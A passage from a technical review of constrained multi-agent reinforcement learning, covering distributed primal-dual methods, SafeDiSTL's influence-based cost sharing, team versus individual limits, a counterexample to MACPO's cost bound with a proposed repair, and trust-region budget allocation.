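To be penalised for the harm it does to others, an agent needs to know their costs and multipliers. Sending these from every agent to every other is impractical in a large team, and the agents may have reason to keep them private. *Distributed* methods let each agent communicate only with agents nearby. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) takes this approach for limits on the team as a whole, and warns that the duality gap can be non-zero.

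*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent its own limit. The agents form a network in which each agent's next state depends on its own action and its neighbours' current states. They try to maximise their average return. Each agent's policy depends on the states of the agents within $\kappa_p$ links and on their policy parameters, the numbers that determine how they act. In the experiment, an agent's preference for an action was 90% its own and 10% the average of its neighbours'.

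In each iteration the agents do the following:

1. Each agent updates its estimates of all the agents' policy parameters and multipliers by averaging the values it receives from its current neighbours, with a correction for unequal numbers of links.
2. The agents run their policies, and each adjusts its own multiplier according to its own measured cost.
3. The agents run their policies again. Each changes its own policy to raise the rewards of nearby agents minus their costs, weighted by its estimates of their multipliers.

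The last step penalises an agent for violations it may have caused elsewhere in its neighbourhood. The table shows what the agents exchange. The number $\kappa$ sets how much further an agent looks when adding up the effects of its actions.

| Information | How far it travels | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions | $2\kappa_p$ links | 2 links |
| Rewards and costs | $\kappa+2\kappa_p$ links | 3 links |
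| An agent's own policy parameters and multiplier | 1 link | 1 link |
| Estimates of everyone's parameters and multipliers | 1 link | 1 link |

The last two kinds of information travel over a separate network, whose links may change between iterations as long as every agent's information eventually reaches all the others. This arrangement limits the sharing of true parameters and multipliers to immediate neighbours, but it does not formally guarantee privacy. Dai and colleagues leave such a guarantee to future work.

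They prove three results. The first bounds the error an agent makes by ignoring distant agents, which shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^{\lceil(\kappa+1)/\kappa_p\rceil}$ (the brackets mean rounding up). With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\kappa=\kappa_p=1$, this factor is 0.81. Raising $\kappa$ to 9 reduces it to about 0.35, but each agent then needs rewards and costs from up to 11 links away. Second, the agents' estimates of one another's multipliers and policies converge to the true values. Third, with high probability, at least one of the joint policies produced is nearly stationary, up to the error from ignoring distant agents. This means that no small change in the policies would raise the Lagrangian by much. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many iterations, with four times as many trial runs in each.

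None of these results guarantees safety. Dai and colleagues note that a stationary policy may break its limits, and they leave the rate at which violations shrink to future work. In the matrix game, for example, if both agents play action 2, neither can raise the Lagrangian by a small change in its policy at any multiplier below 2, so the pair is stationary at twice the permitted cost.

The test used 25 wireless transmitters arranged in a 5×5 grid. Neighbouring transmitters shared access points, and a packet got through only if no other transmitter used the same access point at the same time. Each transmitter had a budget of 3.56 discounted transmissions, where transmitting in every time slot would use 10. All the algorithms started over budget. Over 16 runs, the new method achieved a higher return than an earlier distributed method and MAPPO-Lagrangian, the multiplier-based companion to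 MACPO. It also came within budget sooner than either and finished further below it.

The experiment is a limited test of per-agent safety. Dai and colleagues plot the constraint averaged over all agents, so one transmitter could exceed its budget without this showing in the plot. A transmitter can also always keep within its own budget by staying silent, unlike the cyclist, whose safety depends on the lorry. The grid is also small. When agents use rewards and costs from up to three links away, the nine in the middle receive them from all 25 agents, and even an agent in a corner receives them from 16. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how the method performs when agents can see only a small part of the network.

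### Equal blame for a shared cost

The simplest way to handle a shared cost is to use one multiplier and give every agent the same penalty. In *SafeDiSTL*'s example, three robots are carrying a payload to the right, towards a goal, and it is about to hit an obstacle. One robot should push upwards to steer it clear while the other two keep pushing right. If all three receive the same penalty, the two that were already pushing correctly also learn to change course. Their corrections conflict, and the robots stop making progress.

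Penalising every robot equally for a shared cost gives the right learning signal on average. If a robot's choice has no effect on the cost, its average penalty is the same whatever it does, and with unlimited data it would learn to ignore the penalty. But with a limited number of trials, the robot may happen to push right more often when the others cause a collision, and learn to avoid pushing right. The more robots there are, the more of each robot's penalty comes from the other robots' actions.

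*SafeDiSTL* instead divides the cost according to how strongly each agent could influence it. The requirement is a rule such as "the payload must always stay clear of obstacles", written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. An episode's safety margin is its smallest clearance. The margin is negative if the agents break the rule, and the size of the worst breach is the episode's cost.

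The method first determines when the cost arose. At each step it charges only the amount by which the current breach exceeds the worst one so far:

$$\Delta c_t=\max\big(0,\ \text{breach}_t-\text{worst breach before } t\big).$$

If the payload overlaps the forbidden zone by 0, 2, 5, 3 and 6 centimetres at successive steps, the largest overlap so far increases by 0, 2, 3, 0 and 1 centimetres. These increments add up to 6 centimetres, which is the worst breach.

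Next it calculates how sensitive the episode's safety margin is to each agent's action at that step. This requires a simulator whose equations can be differentiated, so that one can trace the effect of a small change in a push through the rest of the episode. Agent $i$'s sensitivity $z_{i,t}$ is the size of this effect. (The exact margin depends only on the single worst moment, so the method uses a smoothed version for this calculation, which takes other near misses into account.) Each agent's share, and the cost charged to it, are then

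$$w_{i,t}=\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_k z_{k,t}},\qquad \tilde c_{i,t}=n\,w_{i,t}\,\Delta c_t.$$

For the 3-centimetre increment above, suppose the three robots have sensitivities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their charges are then 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9, which average 3, the same as the undivided cost. Each robot learns from its own charge, while the single multiplier still follows the team's undivided cost.

The shares measure influence rather than fault. *SafeDiSTL* uses the size of the sensitivity and discards its direction, so a robot that pushes the payload towards the obstacle can receive the same share as one that pushes equally effectively away from it. The method also divides the cost according to the robots' influence when the breach grows. An earlier push that set the payload on a collision course is therefore penalised only indirectly, through the robot's estimate of its future charges. The paper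 acknowledges that the divided costs give a biased estimate of the direction that reduces the team's cost, so the clearer signal comes with some systematic error.

### What dividing the cost achieved

The paper tested the method in three simulated tasks, with six training runs per algorithm. In the transport task, three agents pushed a package to a goal around one, two or three obstacles. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the package reached the goal without breaking the clearance rule. The equal-shares row gives the best of four variants that split the cost evenly. MAPPO is a standard multi-agent algorithm that ignores costs.

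| | One obstacle | Two obstacles | Three obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeDiSTL* | 35.6 | 16.2 | 3.5 |
| Equal shares | 5.6 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO | 8.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

With one obstacle, the equal-shares variants deadlocked, as expected. They avoided the obstacle in 58% to 75% of episodes but reached the goal in at most 8.4%. *SafeDiSTL* avoided it in 82% and reached the goal in 42%. This comparison is the most informative because the equal-shares variants and *SafeDiSTL* each used a single network for all their agents, whereas MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO trained a separate network for each agent.

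*SafeDiSTL* largely loses its advantage with three obstacles. Its success rate was only 3.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs. It kept clear of the obstacles in 17% of episodes, compared with 21% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and at least 50% for every equal-shares variant. It beat the equal-shares variants only because it reached the goal more often, in 13% of episodes compared with at most 1.7%.

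In the second task, four agents had to pass through two gaps between obstacles while staying close enough together to communicate. *SafeDiSTL* succeeded safely in 43.9% of episodes, compared with 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and at most 12.0% for the equal-shares variants. MAPPO-Lagrangian also gives every agent the same shared cost, so assigning equal costs can't by itself explain the equal-shares variants' poor results.

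In the third task, traffic control, six districts regulated how many vehicles they sent through a common centre with a vehicle limit. *SafeDiSTL* nearly eliminated overloads and completed 71% as many trips as MAPPO, compared with 48% for MACPO and 42% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. But one equal-shares variant completed 79% and kept overloads almost as rare, so dividing the cost by influence brought no clear benefit here. A plausible reason is that a vehicle adds the same amount to the centre's load whichever district it comes from, which leaves less to gain from unequal shares.

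All the tasks used simulators with known, differentiable equations. Where these aren't available, one can estimate the sensitivities by changing each action slightly and rerunning the simulator, which takes more computation. The paper reports no tests on real robots.

### What a team limit leaves out

The case for team limits is partly about how agents learn. Aydeniz and colleagues argue that limits discourage exploration, which is especially harmful in a team, whose members may have to try unusual actions together before they discover how to cooperate. Many algorithms encourage exploration by rewarding randomness in each agent's actions, but random actions near a limit can cause accidents. Aydeniz and colleagues' method, E2C, instead rewards an agent for reaching observations it has rarely seen. It can use one multiplier for the team or one for each agent.

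Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints*, compared the two versions in two simulated tasks where agents had to avoid collisions, with ten runs per method. Both versions generally earned more reward than a constrained baseline without the exploration bonus, and the team version did best in one task. The paper also reports up to 50% fewer unsafe behaviours than common baselines, but that figure is for E2C as a whole, so it doesn't show that a team limit is safer than individual ones.

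At the junction, a team limit has an advantage over penalising each agent only for its own cost. With one multiplier on the total cost, the lorry is penalised when it endangers the cyclist, so it has a reason to wait. But the multiplier depends only on the total cost. Under the team limit of 0.9, the best joint policy is $(0.45,\,1)$, with a reward of 1.45. Both agents then have an expected cost of 0.45, so the total is exactly at the limit while the cyclist is 0.05 over its own. The best policy that respects both individual limits earns 1.40, so the team gains 0.05 of reward by exposing the cyclist to more risk than its limit allows.

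The comparison between team and individual limits varies both whose cost is limited and which agents are penalised when the limit is broken. In E2C's individual version, each agent has its own limit and is penalised only for its own cost, while in the team version all agents are penalised for a common cost. The Lagrangian also allows a third arrangement, in which each agent has its own limit and every agent that can affect its cost is penalised. Dai and colleagues use this arrangement within each neighbourhood, and at the junction it leads to $(0.4,\,1)$ on average. Aydeniz and colleagues didn't test it, so their results don't show whether individual limits themselves reduce performance or whether the agents lacked a reason to protect one another.

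*SafeDiSTL* also allows each robot to keep its own limits, such as a minimum distance from walls, alongside the shared one. Each individual limit has its own multiplier, which follows that robot's cost and not the team average, so it responds to a robot that is over its limit even when the team cost is low. However, the penalty for an individual limit goes only to the robot that incurs the cost. If one robot pushes the payload and the payload forces another robot into a wall, the second robot is penalised, just as the cyclist was. The paper's three comparisons measure only the shared constraints, so they don't show how often this happens.

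## Limiting each agent's step so that the others stay safe

Agents that learn from penalties may break their limits during training. Taking turns from a safe starting policy avoids this, but in every round each agent solves a whole CMDP and at most one uses its solution. Gu and colleagues proposed a way for every agent to update in every round. The agents still update one after another, but each moves only a short distance from its old policy, and that distance shrinks as the others' slack shrinks. This is the theoretical algorithm behind MACPO, whose neural-network version the next section covers. The guarantee that the team's return never falls holds, but the safety guarantee does not, because the lemma behind it omits the most direct effect one agent has on another's cost.

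### Dividing the team's advantage among the agents

The algorithm rests on an identity called the advantage decomposition. Number the agents in the order in which they update. Let $A^h(s,a^{1:h-1},a^h)$ be the expected return that agent $h$'s action adds once agents $1$ to $h-1$ have chosen theirs, while the agents after $h$ follow their old policies. The advantage of the joint action is then

$$A(s,\mathbf{a})=\sum_{h=1}^{n}A^h(s,a^{1:h-1},a^h).$$

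Each term is the expected return with $h$ actions fixed minus the expected return with $h-1$ actions fixed, so the intermediate expected returns cancel when the terms are added. The identity therefore holds for any reward function.

In the matrix game from the previous section, for example, two agents earn 3 if both play action 1, 4 if both play action 2, and 2 otherwise. If each agent plays each action half the time, the expected reward is 2.75. If agent 1 switches to action 2, the expected reward rises to 3, so the action has an advantage of 0.25. If agent 2 then switches to action 2 as well, the reward rises from 3 to 4, an advantage of 1. The two advantages sum to 1.25, the difference between 4 and 2.75. If agent 1 had played action 1 instead, action 2 would have had an advantage of $-0.5$ for agent 2.

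When agent $h$'s turn comes, it estimates what a new policy would add to the team's return:

$$L^{1:h}(\bar\pi^{1:h-1},\hat\pi^h)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\boldsymbol{\pi}},\;a^{1:h-1}\sim\bar\pi^{1:h-1},\;a^h\sim\hat\pi^h}\big[A^h(s,a^{1:h-1},a^h)\big].$$

A bar marks a policy that an agent has already adopted in this round, and a hat marks one that agent $h$ is considering. The weights $\rho_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}$ are counts of the visits to each state under the old joint policy, with later visits discounted. The agents can therefore all use the same data, while each accounts for the policy changes already made.

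Suppose agent 1 in the matrix game raises its probability of action 2 from 0.5 to 0.7. Agent 1's surrogate is 0.1. For agent 2, action 2 now has an average advantage of $0.7\times1-0.3\times0.5=0.55$, and action 1 has an average advantage of $-0.55$. If agent 2 also raises its probability of action 2 from 0.5 to 0.7, it adds 0.22. The total of 0.32 is exactly the increase in reward, from 2.75 to 3.07. Calculating agent 2's gain with agent 1's old policy would have given only 0.1.

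With more than one state, the surrogate is only an estimate, so each agent subtracts a penalty for distance and maximises

$$L^{1:h}(\bar\pi^{1:h-1},\hat\pi^h)-\nu\,D(\pi^h,\hat\pi^h),\qquad \nu=\frac{4\gamma\max_{s,\mathbf{a}}|A(s,\mathbf{a})|}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $D$ is the largest KL divergence in any state, computed with the old policy first. An agent can always keep its old policy, which makes both terms zero, so its best choice is worth at least zero. Gu and colleagues show that the team's return rises by at least the sum of these amounts and so never falls.

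### The bound on each agent's cost

A similar argument bounds the change in a cost. The surrogate uses the old policy's state visits, which causes little error when the step is small. If action probabilities change by about $\varepsilon$, the visits to each state change roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The expected advantage in each state is also roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, since it is zero under the old policy. The error is the product of the change in visits and the expected advantage, so it is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The KL divergence is too, so a large enough multiple of it bounds the error.

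John Schulman and colleagues proved such a bound for a single agent in 2015, in their work on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). For a team whose members draw their actions independently, the divergence of the joint policy is at most the sum of the agents' divergences. Lemma 4.3 of the MACPO paper applies the bound to cost $j$ of agent $i$:

$$J^i_j(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}})\le J^i_j(\boldsymbol{\pi})+L^i_j(\bar\pi^i)+\nu^i_j\sum_{h=1}^{n}D(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h),$$

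$$L^i_j(\bar\pi^i)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\boldsymbol{\pi}},\;a^i\sim\bar\pi^i}\big[A^i_j(s,a^i)\big],\qquad \nu^i_j=\frac{4\gamma\max_{s,a^i}|A^i_j(s,a^i)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Agent $i$'s own update affects the bound through the surrogate $L^i_j$, which can be positive or negative, while the other agents' updates affect it only through their divergences. Gu and colleagues stress that the surrogate doesn't depend on the other agents' new policies, so each agent needs to consider only its own surrogates as long as every agent changes its policy only slightly.

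### How far each agent may move

Remark B.1 of the paper turns the lemma into a step radius, the largest divergence an agent may use. Suppose each agent has one cost. Just before agent $h$ moves, agent $l$'s remaining slack is

$$r^l=c^l-J^l-L^l-\nu^l\sum_{u<h}D^u,$$

where $D^u$ is the divergence that agent $u$ has used in this round, and $L^l=0$ if agent $l$ has not moved yet. Agent $h$'s radius is

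$$\delta^h=\min_{l\ne h}\frac{r^l}{\nu^l}.$$

This protects the others. To protect itself, agent $h$ must also choose a policy that satisfies

$$J^h+L^h+\nu^h\Big(\sum_{u<h}D^u+D^h\Big)\le c^h.$$

(The printed algorithm multiplies the earlier agents' divergences by those agents' own constants, whereas the lemma requires $\nu^h$ throughout. The two agree when all the constants are equal, as in the example below.)

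Each round of the algorithm then goes as follows:

1. Compute the reward and cost advantages of the current joint policy.
2. Draw a random order of the agents.
3. In that order, each agent computes its radius and adopts the policy with the highest penalised surrogate return, among those that lie within the radius and satisfy its own condition.

For example, three agents might have costs of 20, 22 and 24, where each agent has a limit of 25 and $\nu=10$. They update in the order 1, 2, 3. We assume for now that the first two agents' updates leave their own surrogate costs unchanged.

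| Agent | Cost | Radius | Divergence used | Own condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | $L+10D\le5$ |
| 2 | 22 | 0.04 | 0.03 | $L+10D\le2.4$ |
| 3 | 24 | 0.21 | – | $L+10D\le0.1$ |

Agent 2 has a slack of 3 and can tolerate a divergence of 0.3, but agent 3 has a slack of 1 and can tolerate only 0.1, so agent 1's radius is 0.1. After agent 1 uses 0.06, agent 3's slack falls to 0.4, and agent 2 can move by at most 0.04. Agent 2 uses 0.03. Agent 3 then has a radius of 0.21 because the other two agents still have slack, but its own condition limits it to a divergence of 0.01 unless it lowers its surrogate cost. To use 0.05, it needs a policy that lowers that cost by 0.4.

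An agent that lowers its own cost lets the agents after it take larger steps. If agent 2's update reduced its surrogate cost by 1, agent 3's radius would be 0.31 instead of 0.21. The effect is larger when the agent with the least slack goes first. If agent 3 starts the round with a step that uses a divergence of 0.1 and leaves its surrogate cost unchanged, it has no slack left and the next agent cannot move. If the same step lowers its surrogate cost by 2, the next agent's radius is 0.2.

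The formula doesn't count a reduction that an agent has yet to make, since the agent may not make it, so the algorithm can get stuck. If two agents are exactly at their limits, whichever goes first has a radius of zero because of the other, and all the other agents have a radius of zero too. No agent can move in any later round either, even if the two at their limits could easily lower their costs.

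Theorem 4.4 states that if the starting policy is safe, every joint policy the algorithm produces keeps every agent within its limits, and the return never falls. A comment in the pseudocode permits an unsafe starting policy, but if an agent due to be updated later is over its limit, the radius is negative and no policy lies within it.

### How small the steps are

With a largest cost advantage of 1, the constant $\nu=10$ corresponds to a discount factor of only about 0.54. At $\gamma=0.9$ the constant is 360, and at $\gamma=0.99$, a common choice, it is

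$$\nu=\frac{4\times0.99\times1}{(1-0.99)^2}=39{,}600.$$

If another agent has a slack of 1, the radius is then about 0.000025. An agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability could raise the probability of one from 0.5 to about 0.5036. Reaching 0.9 would take about 130 such updates, even if the slack returned to 1 before each one and no other agent used any of it. The neural-network version replaces the calculated radius with a fixed one, and the largest divergence with an average over visited states.

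### A counterexample to the cost bound

Lemma 4.3 is false as printed, so it does not provide the guarantee that would justify taking small steps. The counterexample below is deduced from the paper's definitions and does not appear in the paper.

Two agents start in a state where agent 1 takes a risky action with probability $p$. If it does, they move to a state they never leave, in which agent 2 incurs a cost of 1 at every step. Otherwise they move to a state in which nobody ever incurs a cost. Agent 2's actions make no difference to anything. With $\gamma=0.9$, agent 2's expected cost is

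$$J^2=p\,(0.9+0.9^2+0.9^3+\dots)=9p.$$

If agent 1 raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2, agent 2's cost doubles from 0.9 to 1.8. In the lemma, the advantage $A^2(s,a^2)$ compares agent 2's actions while averaging over agent 1's old policy. All of agent 2's actions lead to the same expected cost, so the advantage is zero in every state. This makes both $L^2$ and $\nu^2$ zero, so the lemma implies that agent 2's cost cannot rise above 0.9.

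The proof uses the wrong cost advantage in one step. TRPO's bound, applied to a joint policy, requires the cost advantage of the joint action, $A^i_j(s,\mathbf{a})$, but the proof uses $A^i_j(s,a^i)$, which averages over the other agents' old policies. The surrogate therefore omits any change in their behaviour, and only the divergence term can account for it.

Multiplying the divergence by a larger constant would not make the lemma true. If $p$ rises from 0.1 by a small amount $\varepsilon$, agent 2's cost rises by $9\varepsilon$, while the divergence is only about $5.6\,\varepsilon^2$. For any fixed constant, $9\varepsilon$ is larger than the multiplied divergence once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and the missing effect becomes relatively more important as steps get shorter.

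The red-light example from Gu and colleagues' paper has the same structure. In the earlier numerical version, car B always drives on, so it has no choices to compare and its cost advantage is zero. But if car A runs the lights 30% of the time instead of 10%, B's expected cost rises from 0.171 to 0.333, above its limit of 0.3.

The lemma is sound when the joint-action advantage equals the own-action advantage, meaning that the other agents' actions don't affect agent $i$'s present or future cost. In that case, there is no need to limit their steps to keep agent $i$ safe.

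### What the error does to the step radius

With $\nu^2=0$ the formula for the radius divides by zero, so suppose agent 2 very slightly influences its own cost. One of its actions in the starting state would cost it 0.001, but it never takes that action. Its constant is then $4\times0.9\times0.001/0.01=0.36$. If its limit is 1, its slack at $p=0.1$ is 0.1, and agent 1's radius is $0.1/0.36\approx0.28$. This is enough to raise $p$ to about 0.44, which would bring agent 2's cost to about 3.95, nearly four times its limit.

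The penalty in the reward objective would keep agent 1's updates small. If the risky action earns the team a reward of 1 and nothing else earns anything, $p$ rises by only about 0.0003 per update. Agent 2 still exceeds its limit after about 40 updates, by less than 0.003, even though the algorithm's safety conditions permit every update. The algorithm then has no permitted update left, so the agents stay at an unsafe policy. Theorem 4.4 therefore fails in this game. Without the penalty, nothing in the algorithm would prevent the much larger breach.

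The radius is also largest when an agent can do little to protect itself, which is when it should be smallest. The agent's constant $\nu^i$ is proportional to the most its own actions can change its cost, so an agent with almost no influence over its cost barely restricts the others. An agent with more influence is better protected because its larger constant happens to cover most of the missing effect. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, the endangered agent's largest own-action advantage is 1 and its slack is 1. Another agent that currently takes an action with probability 0.5 may then change that probability by 0.0036. Even if each unit of probability added 50 to the first agent's cost, the cost would rise by only 0.18. With a slack of 0.01, however, the permitted change would raise the cost by about 0.018, nearly twice the slack.

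### The lemma in later papers

The counterexample concerns the 2021 text. Gu, Grudzien Kuba and colleagues (2023) turned the work into a journal article, *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control*, and anyone relying on that version should check which cost advantage its lemma uses.

Other researchers have built on the original result. In 2023 Zhao, Yang and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, proposed a simpler algorithm, MAFOCOPS, which keeps the own-action cost advantage and takes its worst-case cost guarantee from MACPO's lemma. It first finds the best new policy without regard to whether a neural network can represent it. For agent $h$ with one cost, the new probability of an action is proportional to

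$$\pi^h(a^h|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta(s,a^h)-v\,A^h_{\text{cost}}(s,a^h)}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the action's reward advantage given the earlier agents' new policies, $v$ is a multiplier and $\lambda$ controls how far the policy moves. The algorithm then trains the network to imitate this policy.

The formula penalises an action only for its effect on agent $h$'s own cost. In the counterexample, agent 1 has no cost, so its penalty is zero, and the probability of the risky action rises whenever the action earns more reward. The lemma therefore fails, and so does the cost guarantee that Zhao and colleagues derive from it.

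In October 2026, *SafeDiSTL* still said that the bounds in MACPO's theoretical procedure keep costs feasible "under its assumptions". It said there is no guarantee in practice because of sampling error, local approximations and incomplete searches for a step size. Those problems are real, but the procedure would not protect agent 2 in the counterexample even if the advantages and the optimisation were exact.

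### Repairing the bound

The fix is to use the joint-action advantage for costs as well as for reward. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the single-agent cost bound from Achiam and colleagues using the advantage of the whole action, which for a team is the joint action.

In the counterexample with $p=0.1$, the risky action has a cost advantage of $9-0.9=8.1$ for agent 2, and the alternative has one of $-0.9$. At $p=0.2$ the surrogate is

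$$0.2\times8.1-0.8\times0.9=0.9,$$

which is exactly the increase in agent 2's cost.

The advantage decomposition works for any joint-action advantage, so it can also divide each cost surrogate among the agents. Write $G^k_h$ for the first-order effect of agent $h$'s update on agent $k$'s cost, given the new policies of the agents before $h$. With one cost per agent, the repaired bound is

$$J^k(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}})\le J^k(\boldsymbol{\pi})+\sum_{h=1}^{n}\Big(G^k_h+\tilde\nu^k D(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h)\Big),\qquad \tilde\nu^k=\frac{4\gamma\max_{s,\mathbf{a}}|A^k(s,\mathbf{a})|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

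At the junction, for instance, suppose the lorry moves from $p=0.4$ to 0.5 and the cyclist then moves from $q=0.2$ to 0.3. The lorry's update adds 0.06 to the cyclist's cost and the cyclist's own update adds 0.025, which together account for the whole increase from 0.24 to 0.325. (Each acts only once, so no later states can change and the divergence term isn't needed.)

To stay safe, each agent $h$ must now check every agent's cost before it moves:

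$$J^k+\sum_{l\le h}\big(G^k_l+\tilde\nu^k D^l\big)\le c^k\quad\text{for every agent } k.$$

If the team starts from a safe joint policy, an agent can always meet these conditions by keeping its old policy, which adds nothing to any sum. Every intermediate joint policy is therefore safe, and the argument that the return never falls still holds.

In the three-agent example, the printed radius lets agent 1 use a divergence of 0.06. Suppose the same update also raises agent 3's cost by 0.5 to first order. The sum for agent 3 is $24+0.5+0.6=25.1$, so the repaired condition forbids the update. If the update instead lowers agent 3's cost by 0.5, the sum is 24.1, and agent 3 keeps almost all of its slack. The repaired condition thus counts reductions in other agents' costs in an update's favor. It can also let two agents update when both are at their limits, if the first to move can lower both costs.

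### What the repair requires

The repair requires the critics, which estimate expected returns and costs, to estimate more. An exact version needs a table of each agent's cost advantage for every state and joint action, which is impractical for a large team. The original algorithm already needs one such table for the reward, and the repair adds one for every cost.

An algorithm that learns from samples can avoid these tables. Suppose a critic estimates agent $k$'s expected future cost $V^k(s)$ from the full state. When the team takes a joint action in state $s$ and reaches state $s'$, the quantity

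$$C^k+\gamma V^k(s')-V^k(s)$$

is, if the critic is accurate, a correct estimate on average of the joint-action advantage, because $s'$ already reflects what everyone did. A critic that observes only agent $k$'s surroundings may miss a danger that another agent has just created. The algorithm must also reweight the samples to reflect the new policies of the agents that have already moved, as MACPO already does for the reward.

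Each update must also satisfy more constraints. If $n$ agents have $m$ costs each, an update must satisfy $nm$ cost constraints instead of $m$, and a round of updates needs $n^2m$ cost surrogates instead of $nm$. Ten agents with one cost each need 100 surrogates per round instead of 10. An agent that can affect only its neighbours can leave out the constraints of agents that aren't its neighbours. The agents also have to share their costs and limits during training, much as they must share multipliers when each is penalised for the harm it does to others.

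A correct bound can be even looser than the incorrect one. In the counterexample, the largest joint-action advantage is 8.1, so $\tilde\nu^2=2{,}916$. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.037 and a bound of about 109 on agent 2's cost, which can never exceed 9. The version in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* is tighter because it averages the divergence over visited states and uses the new policy's expected advantage instead of the largest advantage of any action. Its bound is about 9.4, still above the maximum. The bounds are more useful for small steps. With a cost limit of 1, agent 1 could safely raise $p$ to 0.111, and the looser bound guarantees safety up to about 0.102.

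Agents could also avoid computing their effects on each other by assuming the worst-case effects and taking shorter steps. The first-order effect of a policy change is at most proportional to the square root of the divergence between the old and new policies. With $\gamma=0.99$, a largest joint-action advantage of 1 and a slack of 1, allowing for the largest such effect roughly halves the radius that the printed formula would give for the same constant. With a slack of 0.01, it divides the radius by about 50. An agent using this approach would hardly move once another agent came near a limit, even if its own update made every agent safer.

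### Dividing the divergence budget

The three agents in the example share a limited amount of divergence on a first-come, first-served basis. Shek, Shi and Tokekar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation*, study how to divide such a budget deliberately. They start from HATRPO, the method from which MACPO takes its sequential updates, which gives every agent the same maximum divergence. They replace the separate maxima with one total,

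$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}D(\pi^i,\bar\pi^i)\le\delta_{\text{total}},$$

and propose two ways to allocate it.

HATRPO-G allocates the divergence budget greedily. Each agent that has not yet updated its policy finds its best update within the remaining budget and divides the expected gain by the divergence used. The agent with the highest ratio makes its update, its divergence is subtracted from the budget, and the remaining agents repeat the process. HATRPO-W allocates the budget by solving an optimisation problem, similar to how engineers divide transmission power among noisy channels. An agent with a low expected gain per unit of divergence may receive nothing.

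Suppose three agents share a divergence of 0.1, and their gains for equal divergences are in the ratio 3:2:1. For small steps, the best gain an agent can get grows with the square root of its divergence, so the best division is proportional to the squares of 3, 2 and 1, or about 0.064, 0.029 and 0.007. The total expected gain is 8% higher than with equal shares.

Shek and colleagues also give an example in which the allocation changes which solution the players learn. Two players choose numbers, and the reward has a lower peak near (1, 1) and a higher one near (5, 5). Players who start at the lower peak stay there if their steps have equal limits, while both new methods let player 1 move further and reach the higher peak. Across their benchmarks, both methods improved HATRPO's final performance by more than 22.5%, and HATRPO-W had the lower variance.

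Their proof shows that the greedy method achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible surrogate gain. The proof relies on submodularity, which here means that an agent's update adds less when more of the others have already updated. In cooperative tasks, an update often adds more when others have already updated. In the matrix game, agent 2's switch to action 2 adds 0.25 if agent 1 hasn't switched and 1 if it has, so the guarantee doesn't cover that game.

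In *HCPO*, a central "conductor" picks one of several instructions, and the agents choose their actions independently given that instruction. The joint policy's divergence splits instead into a part for the conductor and a part for the agents, and Liu, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove that the return never falls when both update this way. During training, the instruction works like the shared coin toss that closes the duality gap. During execution, each agent has its own local conductor and the agents don't communicate, so they stay coordinated only as far as their local conductors pick the same instruction.

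None of these allocation methods includes costs or limits. At the junction, a rule based only on reward would favour the wrong agent. From $(0.4,\,0.2)$, the same small divergence lets the lorry change its probability by about 22% more than the cyclist, so HATRPO-G would update the lorry first and let it use the whole budget, leaving the cyclist unable to update in that round. But each unit of reward the lorry gains uses 0.6 of the cyclist's slack, compared with 0.2 for each unit the cyclist gains. A rule that divided the gain by the slack used would score the lorry at about 1.7 and the cyclist at 5, so the cyclist would update first.

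## What the deep-learning versions guarantee and what experiments show

The version of MACPO that trains neural networks doesn't calculate how far each agent's policy can change without endangering the other agents. Instead, each agent checks only its own limits and keeps each policy change within a fixed distance. Neither this version nor the later methods covered below can guarantee that every agent stays within its limits during training. In experiments, they often keep safety costs far below those of methods that ignore cost. But many of the test tasks appear to give all agents the same cost, and most of the studies publish only a total or an average, so the results are weak evidence about whether one agent stays safe by making another less safe.

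### From the theoretical algorithm to a neural network

A neural network determines an agent's behaviour in every state through one set of parameters, and a change to any parameter may alter the agent's actions in many states at once. An agent can't check its divergence in every state of a large environment, so Gu and colleagues make several approximations:

| | Theoretical algorithm | MACPO with neural networks |
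|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Largest in any state | Average over visited states |
| Step radius | Computed from the other agents' slack | Fixed number $\delta$ |
| Agent's own cost | Surrogate plus an allowance for all divergence so far | Linear approximation of the surrogate |
| Other agents' limits | Restrict the radius | Play no part |
| Slack available | What remains after earlier agents' updates | Slack at the start of the round |

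On its turn, agent $h$ looks for the change $x$ in its parameters that solves

$$\max_x\ g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^h-c^h+b^{\top}x\le0\quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12x^{\top}Hx\le\delta.$$

The vector $g$ gives the rate at which the team's estimated return changes with each parameter, and $b$ does the same for the agent's own cost. The matrix $H$ converts a parameter change into an approximate average divergence. The agent then tests the solution on the recorded data. If the change doesn't improve the estimated return, or pushes the agent's own estimated cost over its limit, the agent shortens the step and tests again.

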